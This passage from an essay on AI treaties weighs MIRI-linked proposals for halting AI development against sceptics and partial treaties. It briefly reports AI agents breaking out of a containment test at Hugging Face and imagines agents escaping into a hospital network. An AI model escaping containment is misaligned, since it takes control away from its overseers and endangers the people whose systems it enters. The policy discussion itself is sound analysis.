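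In support, they cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. They also cite Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. Nuclear regulators require strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely.

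The other 62 per cent in the survey put the chance below one in ten. All these figures are opinions that nobody can check against past cases. A nuclear engineer can estimate the risk of an accident partly from how often pumps and valves fail, but there is no comparable record for superintelligence. The estimates are a good reason to take the danger seriously, but they give little basis for deciding whether the chance is nearer 2 per cent or 20 per cent.

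Sceptics such as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people can keep control of advanced AI much as they have of other powerful technologies, and that its effects will spread through society over decades. They would rather make society more resilient, and warn that trying to keep AI in a few hands would concentrate power and create new weak points.

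Scher and colleagues reply that defence may not work in time. Defenders might eventually secure every power station against AI-assisted hacking, but attackers could get capable models first. Some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may always be cheaper than the defence against them. July's intrusion at Hugging Face offers some support to both sides. The agents broke out of a test meant to contain them, as MIRI would have feared, but the company stopped them and repaired its systems.

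People who accept that AI is dangerous may still object to the treaty. Scher and colleagues concede that it would give up useful AI capabilities, surrender the American lead, impose costs on industry and risk exposing secrets. It would also require governments to track researchers and control large computers, and an authoritarian leader could abuse those powers. They answer that an uncontrolled race is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in charge of the most powerful technology ever built.

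That is a serious danger, but military enforcement is dangerous too. In the five-developer example, suppose members could remove the outsider's 2 per cent risk by bombing its data centres, but the attack had a 3 per cent chance of starting an equally disastrous war. Members would do better to leave the outsider alone. If the outsider's risk were 90 per cent, the same attack would look justified. Drafters would therefore need much better estimates of these risks than anyone now has before writing a treaty that authorises force.

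Delay would also make people wait longer for whatever medicines and higher incomes advanced AI might bring. Finke's five-year term limits that wait better than an open-ended halt, although Scher and colleagues fear that five years may not be enough to solve the safety problem. They admit that governments are unwilling to sign their agreement today, and propose building up to it through transparency and other confidence-building measures. Those early steps are easier to defend to someone unsure about the risk, because much less would be lost if the fears prove wrong.

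### Harms that suit partial treaties

Many AI harms are bounded, meaning that one case can do only limited damage and a country can respond before the next. If criminals use an AI-generated voice to steal a pensioner's savings, catching some of them helps even if others operate from abroad. Partial enforcement also helps against AI-made abuse images, most privacy violations, and unfair decisions about jobs or benefits. Some offenders will move, but each country that joins a treaty still protects people or makes evidence easier to obtain.

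The damage from accidents with AI agents is often limited too. If forty countries required developers to contain their agents and report escapes, a developer in a forty-first could still let one escape into a hospital's network. The hospital might suffer badly, but the forty countries would have prevented other accidents and learned from those that were reported.

Scher and colleagues place AI-assisted biological weapons among the catastrophes that humanity would probably survive, but the harm from a survivable catastrophe may not stay within one country. If a model in a country outside the treaty helped someone release a contagious pathogen, the disease could spread to every member. Partial membership would still reduce the number of places where such a model could come from, but it would not protect members from a model in a country that had not joined.
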